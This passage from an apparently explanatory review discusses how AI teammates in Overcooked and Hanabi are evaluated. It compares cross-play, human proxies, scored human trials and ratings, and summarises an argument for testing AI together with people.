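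The share of offers not taken up is also an imperfect measure, because it counts an onion as an offer even if the person put it down just to free their hands. The researchers avoided this problem in another test by replacing the person with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner. COLE still left 89% of the onions and MEP left 76%. HSP and fictitious co-play used none and earned no points.

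### When working alone is the better plan

In a kitchen where passing items saves no time, the best plan may be for each cook to make their own soup. This also keeps one player's mistake from holding up the other, so an agent that works alone there is arguably not failing to cooperate.

The reply is weaker in Counter Circuit, where Biswas and colleagues describe passing as more efficient but riskier. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the partner. As an invented example, suppose that two cooks working separately make three soups. If one passes onions and the other uses them, they make five, and if the other ignores them, they make one. With a probability p that the partner joins in, passing is better when

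5p + 1(1 − p) > 3,

or when p is above one half. The agents in the trial took up at most 30% of people's offers in this layout. With partners like these, a sensible person would stop offering, and working alone would become the best plan partly because the agent had made it so.

Biswas and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for constructive interdependence during training:

r = r_task + 0.3 × r_teaming.

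The agents cooperated more, but their task reward stayed about the same. This result gives some support to the reply. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and they report no games between the retrained agents and people.

Counting the objects that change hands also misses some kinds of help. A cook who steps aside in a narrow corridor has helped, but the count stays the same. An agent could have a low count and still be considerate in ways that people would notice and like.

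### Four ways to test a partner

Researchers mostly choose between four yardsticks, which differ greatly in cost.

| Yardstick | Cost | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-play with other agents | Computing time | Human habits, and conventions that all the agents happen to share |
| Scores with human proxies | Recorded human games and training, then only computing time | People unlike those in the records, and learning from one game to the next |
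| Scores with people | Ethics approval, recruitment, payment and supervision | Who did the work, and what it was like to play with the agent |
| People's ratings | A few more minutes in the same sessions | Weak play by a pleasant partner, and prejudice for or against machines |

Paying participants is often the smallest expense in a trial. Zhang and colleagues paid 73 people $11 each, about $800 in all, for sessions with a median length of 34 minutes. Siu and colleagues paid participants only $350 in total in 2021, but their sessions lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours. If a researcher attended every call, the 174 scored games took roughly 45 to 70 hours of staff time. Agents can play that many games with each other or with a proxy unsupervised, so such games are the only practical way to evaluate a method that is still changing every day.

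Nobody knows how much accuracy researchers give up by testing agents in cross-play instead of with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* points out that researchers have rarely checked whether agents rank the same way in both settings. It describes a planned test with 100 participants and four kinds of agent.

The study by Biswas and colleagues is discouraging for proxies, because agents ranked differently with a proxy than with people. In Counter Circuit, HSP scored highest with a proxy (160 points), followed by MEP (140), then COLE and fictitious co-play (100 each). With people, COLE came first and HSP third. The order also changed in Forced Coordination, though fictitious co-play came last with both the proxy and people. The samples are small. The proxies for Hanabi learned from far more human games, so they may do better,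 but nobody has yet checked.

A team's score with a human partner is the most direct measure of whether the team succeeds, but it doesn't always show who is responsible. In the trial by McDonald and Gonzalez, total scores stayed steady while people took over more of the deliveries. Records of who used whose work can show what each partner contributed, and collecting them takes almost no extra effort because the game software already logs every move.

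Ratings reveal problems that neither scores nor records show, but they can also mislead. Some people reported a low workload with the other-play agent, but this was a sign of resignation. In Overcooked, people rated a cross-environment agent as less frustrating than the E3T agent, even though they scored more points with E3T. Someone choosing a partner for a family game might reasonably go by the ratings, but a team whose mistakes have serious consequences would also need the scores.

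### The case for testing AI together with people

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want researchers to apply this kind of testing well beyond games. Most AI benchmarks treat a task as solved when a program beats a person, each working alone. They argue that this steers developers towards replacing people, and that researchers should instead measure how much more a person can achieve with an AI's help. They also cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which a more accurate AI could make a team perform worse because people found the AI harder to predict.

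Researchers have proposed testing AI partners at three levels. Benchmarks without people would screen for basic skills. Simulated people would help developers compare designs quickly. Real participants would test systems that are close to release. These last tests would measure the quality of the result, the effects on the person (such as workload, learning and a sense of control) and how smoothly the two work together. The first level corresponds roughly to self-play or cross-play, and the second to human proxies.

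Human trials are slow and expensive, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that shared platforms and simulated people would reduce the cost. People also vary a great deal, which makes results hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues answer that careful designs can allow for this, for instance by having each person try every system, and that an AI's ability to adapt to different people is itself worth measuring. They admit that simulated people probably show less bias, fatigue and emotion than real ones, and would use them only for early screening.

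Results from Hanabi and Overcooked support the practical part of this argument. Programs that played nearly perfectly with copies of themselves did badly with unfamiliar partners, and nobody could have discovered this by testing them only in self-play. One of the paper's examples is less convincing. It cites the 2021 study by Siu and colleagues for "creative breakthroughs" between people and AI in Hanabi, but that study found no score advantage for the learned agent and considerable frustration among the people who played with it.

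The games give less support to the claim about replacing people. An AI that plays Hanabi well with a person is filling a place that another person could have taken. AI systems that are good teammates score well when tested with people, but an employer might use such a system to replace a human colleague. To find out whether the AI adds anything, researchers also need to know how people do without it.

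Kulveit and colleagues include this comparison in their proposal for a first test, which would use real problems from open-source software. Some participants would work alone and others with an AI, either at the same time or by taking turns, and the AI would also work alone. The researchers would record how many problems each group solved, how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and how well people did afterwards without help. The researchers would also need to measure how skilled each person already was at working with AI, since a difference in that skill could be mistaken for a difference between AI systems. Hanabi has no version for one player, but Overcooked can provide the same comparison in the layouts where one cook can make a soup alone.
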